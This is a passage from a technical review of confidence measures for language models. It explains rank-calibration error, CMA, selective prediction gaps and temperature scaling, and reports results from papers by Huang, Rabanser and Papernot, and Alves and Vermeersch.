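The most recent of these methods is CARE, from Rodriguez and Rohrbach's *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They argue that confidences pushed to 0 and 1 no longer show how answers compare. CARE pools answers to several questions and finds the confidence threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the error rate among accepted answers within a limit. It rewards right answers for confidence above the threshold and wrong answers for confidence below it, with more reward the further the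 confidence is from the threshold. For a fixed threshold, this reward also pushes confidence towards 0 and 1, much as CONQORD's does.

CARE counters that push with two more rewards, one for spreading confidences over the whole range and one for avoiding repeated values. In mathematics tests with Qwen2.5-7B, the full method could answer 42.4% of questions with an error rate of at most 5%. The figure was 30.2% without the reward against repeated values and 20.1% without the reward for spread. An earlier method that scored each confidence only against its own answer reached 0.8%.

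## Rank-calibration: testing whether mean quality rises with confidence

Huang, Li and colleagues called ordering on average "rank-calibration" in *Uncertainty in Language Models*. They proposed it as a standard after finding three problems with the measures researchers were using in 2024.

### Three problems with graded answers

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on 11,322 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset with reference answers. They graded each answer from 0 to 1 using Rouge-L, which measures how much of the answer's wording matches the reference.

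To compute AUROC, the analyst must label each answer right or wrong, which means choosing a Rouge-L cut-off above which an answer counts as right. The choice of cut-off changed which confidence score looked best. The answer's probability, the product of its token probabilities, did worse than the other scores when the cut-off was below 0.2 and better than all of them when it was above 0.8. Huang and colleagues see no principled way to choose the cut-off.

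The effect can be reproduced with four answers of quality 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. Scores X and Y both rank them correctly, except that X swaps the two worst and Y swaps the two best. With a cut-off of 0.2, only the worst answer counts as wrong, and AUROC is 0.67 for X and 1 for Y. With a cut-off of 0.8, only the best answer counts as right, and AUROC is 1 for X and 0.67 for Y. With a cut-off of 0.5, AUROC is 1 for both.

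The cut-off matters more when many answers are partly right. In the Meadow dataset, the model reads the abstract of a paper on COVID-19 and writes a title for it. Few titles match the real one exactly or miss it altogether, so many grades lie in the middle, and moving the cut-off slightly reclassifies many answers.

The second problem is that scores have different scales. Many of them measure uncertainty, so a lower value should mean a better answer. Semantic entropy, for example, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups. It can exceed 100. Three other scores use a second model to judge how much each pair of sampled answers agrees. "Degree" is one minus the average agreement and stays between 0 and 1. "Eigenvalue" is roughly the number of distinct meanings and depends on how many answers the researcher samples. "Eccentricity" measures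 how scattered the answers are. ECE applies only to numbers that can be read as probabilities, so it can't compare these scores.

Finally, some measures rise when the model becomes more accurate, even if its confidence ranks the answers no better. If every answer has a quality between 0.9 and 1, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve is high for any confidence score, even a random one. Huang and colleagues criticize AUROC for the same reason, but the criticism is weaker there because a random score has an expected AUROC of 0.5 at any accuracy.

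### The definition

Rank-calibration starts from the regression function, reg(c), which is the mean quality of all answers with confidence c. A score is rank-calibrated if, for every confidence c that occurs,

share of answers with confidence of at least c = share of answers whose mean quality is at least reg(c)

where an answer's "mean quality" is the value of reg at its confidence, not its own grade. An answer in the top 10% by confidence must therefore also be in the top 10% by the mean quality found at its confidence. The rank-calibration error is the average gap between the two shares:

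RCE = E | P(C′ ≥ C) − P(reg(C′) ≥ reg(C)) |

Here C is the confidence of a randomly chosen answer and C′ that of another. For an uncertainty score, the first inequality is reversed.

This definition avoids the first two problems. It uses the grades as they are, so it needs no cut-off, and it compares only percentiles, so the units of the score don't matter.

### Estimating the error

The regression function is unknown, and a score with many decimal places may give each answer a different confidence. Huang and colleagues therefore estimate RCE from groups:

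1. Sort the answers by confidence and divide them into groups of equal size.
2. Compute the mean confidence and the mean quality of each group.
3. For each group, find the share of the *other* groups with mean confidence at least as high, and the share with mean quality at least as high.
4. Average the absolute differences between the two shares.

With four groups of two, the eight answers from the opening example give:

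| Group | Mean confidence | Mean quality | Others at least as confident | Others at least as good | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| C, D | 0.90 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| E, F | 0.80 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| G, H | 0.55 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The RCE is (2/3 + 1/3 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25. B, the wrong answer with confidence 0.95, accounts for all of it. If B were right, A and B would tie with C and D for the best quality, and the only remaining gap would be 1/3, for the top group.

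An indication diagram plots each group's percentile in uncertainty on the horizontal axis and its percentile in mean quality on the vertical axis. If a score is rank-calibrated, its groups lie on the falling diagonal. Groups below the diagonal, such as A and B, are worse than their confidence suggests, and groups above it, such as C and D, are better. The diagram can therefore show where a score is miscalibrated, whereas RCE measures only how much it is overall. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, the diagram shows that eccentricity gives high uncertainty to many good answers.

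As with ECE, the result depends on the grouping. With two groups of four answers, the estimate falls to 0 because the mean qualities, 0.75 and 0.25, are in the right order. Applying the definition directly to the five distinct confidence values gives 0.20. Huang and colleagues use 20 groups.

### How rank-calibration relates to calibration

When answers are simply right or wrong, a rank-calibrated confidence score can differ from a calibrated one only in its scale. Huang and colleagues prove that exactly one strictly monotone map turns a rank-calibrated score into a calibrated confidence. They also prove that every strictly monotone map of a calibrated confidence score is rank-calibrated. The map is increasing for a confidence score and decreasing for an uncertainty score. The proof below uses confidence.

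If a score is rank-calibrated, reg is strictly increasing over the confidence values that occur. For any two such values, fewer answers have confidence at or above the higher value than at or above the lower one. By the definition, fewer answers must then have a reg value at or above that of the higher confidence than at or above that of the lower. This is possible only if mean quality is greater at the higher confidence.

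For right-or-wrong grades, reg(c) is the share of answers at confidence c that are right. Replacing every confidence c with reg(c) gives a calibrated score. Since reg is strictly increasing, it gives different confidences different new values. The answers with new value p are therefore exactly those that had some single confidence c, and the share of them that are right is reg(c) = p. No other strictly increasing map would work, because calibration requires the new value at c to equal reg(c).

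Conversely, any strictly increasing rescaling of a calibrated score is rank-calibrated. If a score is calibrated, then reg(c) = c, so mean quality rises with confidence. Rescaling changes the confidence value of each set of answers but keeps the same answers together and the sets in the same order, so mean quality still rises.

For example, a model may state 99% confidence for answers that are right 80% of the time and 95% for answers that are right 60% of the time. The model is badly overconfident but rank-calibrated, and replacing 99% with 80% and 95% with 60% would make it calibrated.

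In practice the developer has to estimate the map from graded answers. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, used Platt scaling, which passes a score s through the S-shaped function σ(As + B) and chooses A and B to fit held-out answers. This keeps the order of the scores, but it calibrates them exactly only if the true map has that shape. They applied it to an entropy score and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to state the resulting probabilities. For comparison, they trained a second copy with a reward based on the Brier score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not used in training, the first model had an AUROC of 0.667 and an ECE of 0.03, while the second had an AUROC of 0.669 and an ECE of 0.33. Since the two models ranked answers about equally well, the difference in calibration probably came from the scale of their stated probabilities.

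### Why RCE and ECE can differ freely

A calibrated score always has an RCE of 0. But when RCE and ECE are both above 0, neither constrains the other. Huang and colleagues prove that for any a and b in (0, ½], some confidence score has an RCE of a and an ECE of b.

Their construction uses confidence scores unrelated to quality. Suppose a model states 0.4 for half of its answers and 0.6 for the other half, and is right 70% of the time in both cases. The ECE is the average of 0.3 and 0.1, or 0.20. The RCE compares the share of answers with at least a given confidence to the share with at least the corresponding mean quality. At 0.6, these shares are ½ and 1, so the gap is ½. At 0.4, both shares are 1, so the gap is 0. The RCE is the average of the two gaps, or 0.25.

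Changing the accuracy to 80% raises the ECE to 0.30 but does not change the RCE. Spreading the answers evenly over four confidence values with the same average raises the RCE to 0.375. The ECE stays the same if all four values are below the accuracy. In general, an uninformative score has an RCE of (1 − Σp²)/2, where p is the share of answers at each confidence value.

This formula also shows a weakness that Huang and colleagues don't discuss. All of these scores have an AUROC of 0.5, yet their RCEs range from almost 0 to ½. If a model states one confidence for 99% of its answers and another for the remaining 1%, regardless of their quality, its RCE is only 0.01. If it always states the same confidence, its RCE is 0.

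### Direction without strength

A confidence score can have a low RCE even if it is only slightly informative. Suppose a model uses two confidence levels equally often and is right 50% of the time at the lower level and 51% at the higher one. Mean quality rises with confidence, so the RCE is 0, but the AUROC is 0.505, barely better than chance. If the accuracies were 0% and 100%, the RCE would still be 0 and the AUROC would be 1.

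Rank-calibration error (RCE) measures whether mean quality rises with confidence, but not by how much. The size of the increase matters for a program that releases only high-confidence answers. If the high-confidence half of its answers is 51% accurate and the other half is 50% accurate, discarding the low-confidence half raises accuracy by only half a percentage point.

RCE also doesn't distinguish a useless score from a harmful one. It is ½ for a finely spread score that is either unrelated to quality or perfectly reversed, with the worst answers given the highest confidence. AUROC would be 0.5 for the unrelated score and well below that for the reversed one.

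### Results on the models of 2024

For GPT-3.5 with Rouge-L grades, the estimated RCEs were as follows, with lower values being better. SQuAD asks about passages supplied in the prompt.

| Score | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD | Meadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.037 | 0.056 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.059 | 0.052 | 0.100 | 0.113 |
| Degree | 0.126 | 0.048 | 0.270 | 0.130 |
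| Eigenvalue | 0.129 | 0.062 | 0.269 | 0.131 |
| Eccentricity | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.222 | 0.278 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.181 | 0.487 | 0.168 | 0.289 |

Answer probability had the lowest error on all four datasets, but this doesn't hold for every model. For the base version of Llama-2 7B on TriviaQA, answer probability had an RCE of 0.206, compared with 0.026 for degree.

The ranking of confidence measures can also change with the grading method. METEOR is another measure of overlap with the reference, but it also accounts for word order. When Huang and colleagues graded GPT-3.5's TriviaQA answers with METEOR, the RCE of answer probability rose from 0.038 to 0.146, and degree and eigenvalue did better at 0.131. RCE doesn't require a cut-off, but the analyst still has to choose a quality score.

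The sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's answers are, affected the RCE of some scores much more than others. As it rose from 0.5 to 1.5 on TriviaQA, the RCE of answer probability fell only from 0.041 to 0.034, while that of degree fell from 0.210 to 0.059. A likely reason is that the model repeats itself at a low temperature, so many questions get the same degree.

Verbalised confidence did badly, but Huang and colleagues asked for it with a single simple prompt and did not try to improve it. Its RCE of 0.487 on Natural Questions suggests that the model almost always gave the same number. If every group has the same mean confidence, the confidence share in step 3 is 1 for all of them, while the quality shares run evenly from 0 to 1, so the average gap is ½. The definition would give a constant score an RCE of 0, so the estimator's result is more sensible here.

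### How far to trust the estimate

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator has not had a thorough statistical analysis. Such an analysis would have to address the effect of sample size. When they used only 20% of the TriviaQA answers, the RCE of answer probability rose from 0.038 to 0.061, and that of semantic entropy from 0.059 to 0.098. They call the results fairly stable, but all six scores had higher errors on the smaller sample, under both of the quality scores they tried.

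The direction is due to chance. In a small sample, groups with similar mean quality can easily swap order, and if a score is truly rank-calibrated, a swap can only raise the estimate above 0. In the extreme case of the model with accuracies of 50% and 51%, with 11,322 answers in two groups, the truly less accurate group would score higher about one time in seven, and the estimated RCE would then be 1 instead of 0. Noise makes the estimator somewhat sensitive to a score's strength, because weak scores have more groups that can swap, but how sensitive it is depends on the sample size.

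If a confidence score is useless and the groups' qualities fall in random order, the expected RCE estimate with 20 groups is 21/60, or 0.35, rather than the ½ given by the definition. Verbalised confidence and eccentricity on Meadow, at 0.289 and 0.278, are therefore closer to random than a comparison with ½ suggests. RCEs from samples of different sizes or with different numbers of groups are not directly comparable.

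Researchers are still working on the same difficulty for ordinary calibration. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, note that nobody can estimate ECE with guaranteed accuracy without assumptions about the data. They propose a measure called rankECE, which compares answers that have neighbouring predicted probabilities, and find that it approximates ECE better than grouping does. Despite its name, rankECE tests calibration and is no substitute for RCE.

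### Repair by histogram binning

A strictly increasing rescaling can't improve RCE, so Huang and colleagues use histogram binning, which can change the order of the answers. They split the graded answers into a calibration half and a test half, and divide the score's range into intervals. They then replace every score in an interval with the mean quality of the calibration answers in that interval.

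With the same four groups as before, histogram binning would score A and B at 0.5, C and D at 1, E and F at 0.5, and G and H at 0. Under the definition, the RCE falls to 0, and AUROC rises from 0.75 to 0.875. These results make the method look better than it is, because the same answers are used to set the new scores and to test them.

With separate halves, binning still lowered the RCE. For GPT-3.5's semantic entropy with Rouge-L grades, it fell from 0.059 to 0.026 on TriviaQA, from 0.052 to 0.030 on Natural Questions, from 0.100 to 0.037 on SQuAD and from 0.113 to 0.063 on Meadow. The RCE fell in all 24 combinations of dataset, quality score and temperature that Huang and colleagues report. They warn that the correction is specific to one benchmark, so a developer would need new graded answers for a new kind of question. Binning also gives all answers in an interval the same score, which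 discards any ordering within it.

Isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing curve to the data, can improve rank-calibration because it may merge neighbouring values. Huang and colleagues write that it can't, but that is true of strictly increasing maps such as Platt scaling. In the example, isotonic regression would give A, B, C and D a shared score of 0.75, because their groups are out of order, and leave E and F at 0.5 and G and H at 0. Mean quality would then rise with the score, and AUROC would be 0.81. Walz, Eberl and Gneiting (2025), in *Assessing Monotone Dependence*, mention the general result that, for right-or-wrong outcomes, the standard algorithm for isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing map with the highest AUROC.

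### Later use and a rival measure

RCE has since become one of several established metrics for language models, and is included in the systematic review *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025). In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) report both RCE and AUROC for 46 uncertainty scores, using three small open models and four tasks. One task requires long answers, which are rated by how many of their claims Wikipedia supports. Agnimo and colleagues count a quality below 0.5 as an error when they compute AUROC, but use the full quality scale for RCE.

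They also find that the ranking of the 46 scores by AUROC on one task does little to predict their ranking on another. Kendall's tau between the rankings averaged only 0.09 to 0.13 across tasks with the same model, but ranged from 0.30 to 0.71 across models on the same task. This fits the variation in the 2024 RCE results, and it means a developer has to test scores on the task at hand.

Other researchers avoid the cut-off by extending AUROC to graded quality. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026), a benchmark for automatic grading by language models, uses the C index, the probability that the better of two answers with different qualities has the higher confidence, with ties in confidence counted as half. It equals AUROC when answers are either right or wrong.

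Walz and colleagues propose the coefficient of monotone association, or CMA, which gives more weight to pairs that are further apart in the quality ranking. It too equals AUROC for right-or-wrong grades, and ½ is the value for a random score. When no two answers have the same quality, CMA is a weighted average of the AUROCs at all possible cut-offs:

CMA = 6 ∫ α(1 − α) AUROC(α) dα

where α, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of answers that the cut-off counts as wrong. The weight is greatest when the cut-off divides the answers in half. For scores X and Y from the four-answer example, the three possible cut-offs have weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Both scores get 0.3 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.90, so the dispute over which of them is better disappears.

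Walz and colleagues recomputed the results of 2024 with CMA and found it only loosely related to RCE. The table shows both measures for the chat version of Llama-2 7B with Rouge-L grades:

| Score | TriviaQA, RCE | TriviaQA, CMA | SQuAD, RCE | SQuAD, CMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.024 | 0.750 | 0.052 | 0.559 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.034 | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.513 |
| Eigenvalue | 0.061 | 0.763 | 0.143 | 0.429 |
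| Degree | 0.062 | 0.765 | 0.177 | 0.423 |
| Eccentricity | 0.141 | 0.721 | 0.239 | 0.475 |

Answer probability on SQuAD and degree on TriviaQA have similar RCEs (0.052 and 0.062), but degree on TriviaQA orders answers far more strongly, with a CMA of 0.765 compared with 0.559. On TriviaQA, answer probability has the lowest RCE of the five scores but the fourth-highest CMA.

Degree on SQuAD is more worrying. Its CMA of 0.423 means that better answers tended to get lower confidence, yet its RCE of 0.177 is about half of what a random order would give. A sharp drop in quality among the most confident answers could produce this. If the two most confident of 20 groups had the lowest quality and the other 18 were in perfect order, the RCE would be 0.19. If quality rose only slightly across those 18 groups and fell steeply in the top two, the CMA would be below ½.

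Walz and colleagues consider CMA easier to use and interpret than RCE. It also has statistical theory that RCE lacks, including a test of whether one score is better than another. CMA is therefore the better measure for choosing between scores, but it can't show where an ordering fails. The eight answers have a respectable CMA of 0.75 even though their mean quality drops at the highest confidence. An indication diagram shows the drop, which matters most to a program that releases only its most confident answers.

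## Selective prediction: what recalibration can and cannot repair

A selective system releases an answer only when its confidence passes a threshold. Otherwise it abstains or refers the question to a person. Selective prediction is the main practical reason to judge confidence by its ordering. If reviewers have time to check half of all answers, they should get the half with the lowest confidence, and only the ranking determines which answers those are. In the opening example, the reviewers would get E, F, G and H, and the system would release A, B, C and D, of which three are right. The scale matters only when someone derives the threshold from the costs of errors and reviews, because that calculation requires probabilities.

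### The accuracy-coverage curve

The accuracy-coverage curve plots the accuracy of the released answers against coverage, the share of questions the system answers. The accuracy-rejection curve is its mirror image and plots the same accuracy against the share of questions the system declines. Lowering the threshold raises coverage until the system answers every question, at which point the curve reaches the model's overall accuracy.

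Tied answers need a rule for drawing the curve between them. To avoid ties here, suppose that A has slightly higher confidence than B, C than D, and E than F. The system then releases the eight answers one by one in alphabetical order:

| Last answer released | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |
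| Accuracy | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy with perfect ordering | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The perfect-ordering curve shows the accuracy a system would have if it released every right answer before any wrong one. For a model with overall accuracy a, the curve's height at coverage c is 1 when c is at most a, and a/c when c is greater than a, because the system has run out of right answers.

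B, the wrong answer with confidence 0.95, causes the entire gap between the two curves. The system loses half of its possible accuracy at 25% coverage but none at 75%, where it would have released B anyway.

The area under the curve, computed as the average over the eight coverage levels, is 0.68 for the actual ordering and 0.82 for the perfect one.

As Huang and colleagues objected, this area depends on overall accuracy, a, as well as on ordering. If confidence is random, the released answers are on average as accurate as all the answers, so the expected area equals a. With perfect ordering and many answers, the area is a − a ln a. A model that is right 90% of the time and assigns confidence at random therefore has a larger expected area (0.90) than a model that is right half the time and orders its answers perfectly (0.85).

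The area between the two curves, called the excess area under the risk-coverage curve (E-AURC), is a fairer measure. It is 0.14 in the example. But E-AURC still depends on accuracy. For a model with accuracy a, an uninformative score has an expected E-AURC of −a ln a, which is 0.35 if the model is right half the time and 0.09 if it is right 90% of the time. A more accurate model can therefore have a lower E-AURC without ordering its answers any better.

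### What the gap consists of

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, set out to explain why real systems fall short of the perfect-ordering curve. They define the selective-classification gap at coverage c as

gap(c) = accuracy with perfect ordering at c − actual accuracy at c

Part of this gap may be beyond the reach of any confidence score. Let p be the true chance that the model's answer to a given question is right, given everything in the question. The best a score can do is to release the answers with the highest p first. The ranking error is the accuracy lost by releasing others:

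ranking error(c) = mean p of the best share c of answers − mean p of the answers actually released

The rest of the gap is the difference between the perfect-ordering curve and the accuracy of that best achievable selection. It exists because p is often strictly between 0 and 1.

The calibrated model from the background section illustrates the split. It gives ten answers at 0.90, of which nine are right, and ten at 0.60, of which six are right. If it releases only the first ten, its accuracy is 0.90. Perfect ordering would give 1, so the gap is 0.10. The same curve can arise with different amounts of ranking error. If each of the ten released answers really had a 90% chance of being right, the ranking error would be 0. If instead nine of them were certain to be right and one was certain to be wrong, and six of the answers at 0.60 were certain to be right, a better score could have released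 ten right answers, and the ranking error would be the whole 0.10.

The ranking error is a stricter test than rank-calibration because it also counts distinctions that the score fails to make among answers with the same confidence. The model is rank-calibrated whether or not the score makes those distinctions.

Rabanser and Papernot go further and bound the gap by a sum of five terms, here for questions with two possible labels, 0 and 1:

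| Term | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | Errors that even the best possible model would make on the released questions | Mean of 1 − b, where b is the best model's chance of being right |
| Approximation error | Errors due to a model too limited to match the best one | Mean of \|p − q\|, where q is the chance that the label is 1 |
| Ranking error | Accuracy lost by releasing the wrong answers | As above |
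| Statistical noise | Chance variation in a test on n answers | C√(ln(1/δ)/n), for a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, where C is a constant |
| Residual slack | Incomplete training, and differences between training and test data | Sum of the two |

The formula for approximation error doesn't match the term's meaning, so the bound can fail. Suppose every question has a 10% chance of the label 1, and the model always answers 1. It is right 10% of the time at every coverage. At a coverage of 10%, perfect ordering would give an accuracy of 1, so the gap is 0.90. Bayes noise is 0.10, since the best model would always answer 0. The ranking error is 0 because all answers are equally likely to be right, and the approximation error is 0 because p and q are both 0.10. The three terms add up to 0.10, which is less than the gap of 0.90.

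The bound holds if approximation error is measured by b − p, the model's shortfall from the best one. But Bayes noise and approximation error then cover the whole gap before the ranking error is added. The five terms overlap too much for each to account for its own share of the gap, although Rabanser and Papernot's description of them as an "error budget" suggests that they do. The two-part split into ranking error and the rest is exact, and it is enough to determine what recalibration can do.

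### Why a strictly increasing map changes nothing

A strictly increasing map turns each confidence threshold into one on the new scale that accepts the same answers. The accuracy, the gap and the ranking error at any coverage therefore do not change. Platt scaling is such a map if its slope is positive.

Such recalibration cannot lower the approximation error as Rabanser and Papernot define it, although they write that it does. That error depends only on the model's answers and on which of them the system releases, and the recalibration map changes neither. Recalibration improves the confidence values, but a selective system with fixed coverage uses them only to rank answers.

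### When temperature scaling reorders answers

Temperature scaling is the most widely used method of recalibration for neural networks. A network that chooses among several options first computes a raw score for each, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all logits by a number T before the conversion. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. The top option stays the same, and its probability is

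top probability = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−d / T))

where the sum runs over the other options and d is the top option's lead over each of them.

With two options there is only one lead, and a larger lead means a higher top probability at every T, so the order of the answers can't change. With three or more it can:

| Logits | Leads | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
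| 2, 0, 0 | 2 and 2 | 0.787 | 0.965 |
| 1.5, 0, −10 | 1.5 and 11.5 | 0.818 | 0.953 |

The first answer has two rivals at a distance of 2. The second has one closer rival and another that takes almost no probability. At T = 1, the first answer's two rivals together take more probability than the second answer's closer rival. Lowering T shrinks the share of distant rivals faster, and below about 0.72 the closer rival takes more than those two combined. In general, a very low temperature ranks answers by their lead over the runner-up, and a very high one ranks them by their lead over the average option.

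Such swaps need not be rare, although Rabanser and Papernot argue that they are because the top probabilities of two answers are equal only at isolated temperatures. The top probabilities of the two answers above are equal only at T = 0.72, yet their order at every higher temperature is the reverse of their order at every lower one. How common swaps are depends on how many pairs have their crossing point between 1 and the temperature that the developer chooses, which has to be measured. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge earlier experiments in which temperature scaling slightly improved AUROC.

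### Flat stretches and richer maps

Isotonic regression can map different confidences to the same score, as with A, B, C and D in the opening example. If the desired coverage includes only some of the tied answers, the system has to choose among them arbitrarily, which can raise or lower accuracy compared with using the original confidences. With the original confidences, a system that releases a quarter of the answers would release A and B, with an accuracy of 0.50. With the merged scores, it would release two of the four tied answers at random, with an expected accuracy of 0.75. But merging C and D with E and F would lose a correct distinction, because those pairs were already in the right order.

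Recalibration that can change the order of answers can also make it worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives all answers in a bin the same confidence, whether or not they were in the right order. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis that contains an earlier version of the study, lists vector scaling, which adjusts the logits of each class separately, and a form of binning as ways to improve a ranking. The later paper advises against both, citing experiments by Le-Coz and colleagues in which the two methods consistently lowered AUROC.

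### Which interventions shrank the gap

Rabanser and Papernot tested four confidence scores on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with three image-recognition networks of different sizes. The baseline was the network's top probability, and the second score was the same probability after temperature scaling. The third came from self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples as training proceeds. The fourth was a deep ensemble, which averages the outputs of five networks trained from different random starting points. Each cell gives the gap area followed by the ECE, as Rabanser reports them:

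| Score | Small network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

The clearest result is for the small network, where temperature scaling removed almost all of the calibration error without changing the gap. With 100 classes, many answers could have changed places in the confidence ranking, so this is good evidence that the reordering has little effect in practice. On StanfordCars, a set of photographs of 196 types of car, temperature scaling again changed the gap by at most 0.001, while the ensemble reduced it from 0.176 to 0.159 for the small network and from 0.030 to 0.022 for ResNet-18.

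The two methods that did shrink the gap, self-adaptive training and ensembles, are harder to compare with temperature scaling. Temperature scaling keeps the network's answers, so accuracy stays fixed. The other two methods can also change the answers, and a more accurate model has a smaller gap even if its ordering is no better. If an ensemble raised accuracy from 75% to 80%, for instance, the gap area of an uninformative score would fall by 17%. The ensemble of ResNet-18 networks reduced the gap on CIFAR-100 by 21%. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that training methods can affect ranking and accuracy at once.

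To look for unused ranking information more directly, they also trained a second network to predict from a ResNet-18's internal features whether the ResNet-18's answer would be wrong. They compared the squared error of these predictions with that of the model's own confidence. On CIFAR-100, the second network's advantage over the plain and the temperature-scaled probabilities grew substantially during training, but it stayed near zero for self-adaptive training and the ensemble. This suggests that the features contained information about errors that the top probability did not reflect, but it does not prove it, because squared error also improves when predictions are merely better calibrated.

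Rabanser and Papernot ran a smaller set of experiments on Gemma 3, a family of open language models from Google. They used the probability of the first answer token as confidence on two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge (school science) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). For the 4-billion-parameter version, temperature scaling lowered the ECE without shrinking the gap, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies reduced both.

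They also report that the gap is smaller for the version with 12 billion parameters. The last two columns of the table, which are not in the paper, put that result in context:

| Model and test | Accuracy | Gap area | Gap area of an uninformative score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 12B, ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 0.35 |
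| Gemma 3 4B, MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 0.37 |

Both models close about 65% of the gap that an uninformative score would leave, so the larger model's smaller gap is about what its higher accuracy alone would produce. There is no sign that it orders its answers better.

The 4B model's gap area was 0.316 on the quarter of MMLU questions that Rabanser and Papernot classed as noisiest, based on how far people and language models agreed on them, and 0.018 on the easiest quarter. An uninformative score has an expected gap area of at most 0.368 at any accuracy, so confidence on the noisiest questions was nearly useless for selection. Recalibration would not help there, and if the questions are ambiguous, no other score would help much either.

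### Gated automation in 2026

In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) test different confidence scores on the same answers, so that differences in accuracy cannot be mistaken for differences in ordering. They work at the consulting company Egen AI and study systems that act on an answer without review if its confidence is high enough. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, answered 10,705 questions, nearly all from SQuAD and 164 from TruthfulQA, and got 81% right.

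Their own score is a "confidence score head", a logistic regression with 2,305 parameters. It takes the language model's internal state at the last token of the answer and outputs a probability that the answer is right. They fitted it on about 75,000 graded answers to other questions from the same datasets, without changing the language model. For models behind an interface that doesn't expose their internal states, they trained three classifiers that use only the text of the passage, question and answer.

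The baselines needed no training on graded answers. They were the average probability of the answer's tokens, the verdict of Laya, the openly available model that chooses among supplied options, a separate call in which Gemma judged its own answer, and verbalised confidence. The last four columns of the table give the ECE before and after Platt scaling, and the coverage each score allows if the released answers must be at least 90% or 95% accurate:

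| Score | AUROC | ECE | ECE after Platt scaling | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score head | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.006 | 85.5% | 62.1% |
| Text-only classifier (random forest) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 73.1% | 22.7% |
| Token probability | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Laya | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 57.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemma as judge | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
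| Verbalised confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.009 | 0% | 0% |

A developer who chose by raw ECE would have picked one of the last three scores, which are the worst for this purpose. Platt scaling then made all the scores almost equally well calibrated, but it couldn't improve their AUROCs or coverage. The head's advantage came from information the other scores lacked.

The choice of tokens also affects the ordering. Token probability reached an AUROC of 0.80 only when Alves and Vermeersch averaged it over the tokens of the short answer alone. When they also included the formatting and the explanatory sentence that Gemma generated with each answer, the AUROC fell to 0.64.

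AUROC doesn't fully determine how useful a score is to a selective system. Token probability and all three text-only classifiers each had an AUROC of 0.80, but their coverage at 95% accuracy ranged from 9.0% to 22.7%. AUROC counts all right-wrong pairs equally, while coverage at a strict accuracy target depends on the errors among the most confident answers. With 81% of answers right, a perfect ordering could release 85% of all answers at 95% accuracy, compared with the head's 62%.

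At that target, the wrong answers released without review make up about 3% of all answers. Reviewers get 38% of all answers, and 43% of those are wrong. The threshold that meets the target is 0.53. The head's raw scores are far too low to be read as probabilities, partly because Alves and Vermeersch gave right answers less weight in training. Treating the scores as probabilities and setting the threshold at 0.95 would send many right answers to review.

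Alves and Vermeersch had chosen the thresholds on the same answers they used for testing, so they repeated the analysis with separate sets of answers. The head's coverage at 95% accuracy barely changed, at 61.9%. But one of the text-only classifiers, with its threshold set for 97% accuracy, released answers that were only 94.2% accurate.

The head's ranking transferred better to new datasets than its threshold did. On six other question-answering datasets, where Gemma was right 65% of the time, the head's average AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.73 for the next best score. But at a fixed threshold of 0.5, the accuracy of the released answers fell from 95% to 88%. Even with a threshold chosen on the new answers, only 20.7% of them could be released at 95% accuracy using the head, and no more than 0.4% using any other score.

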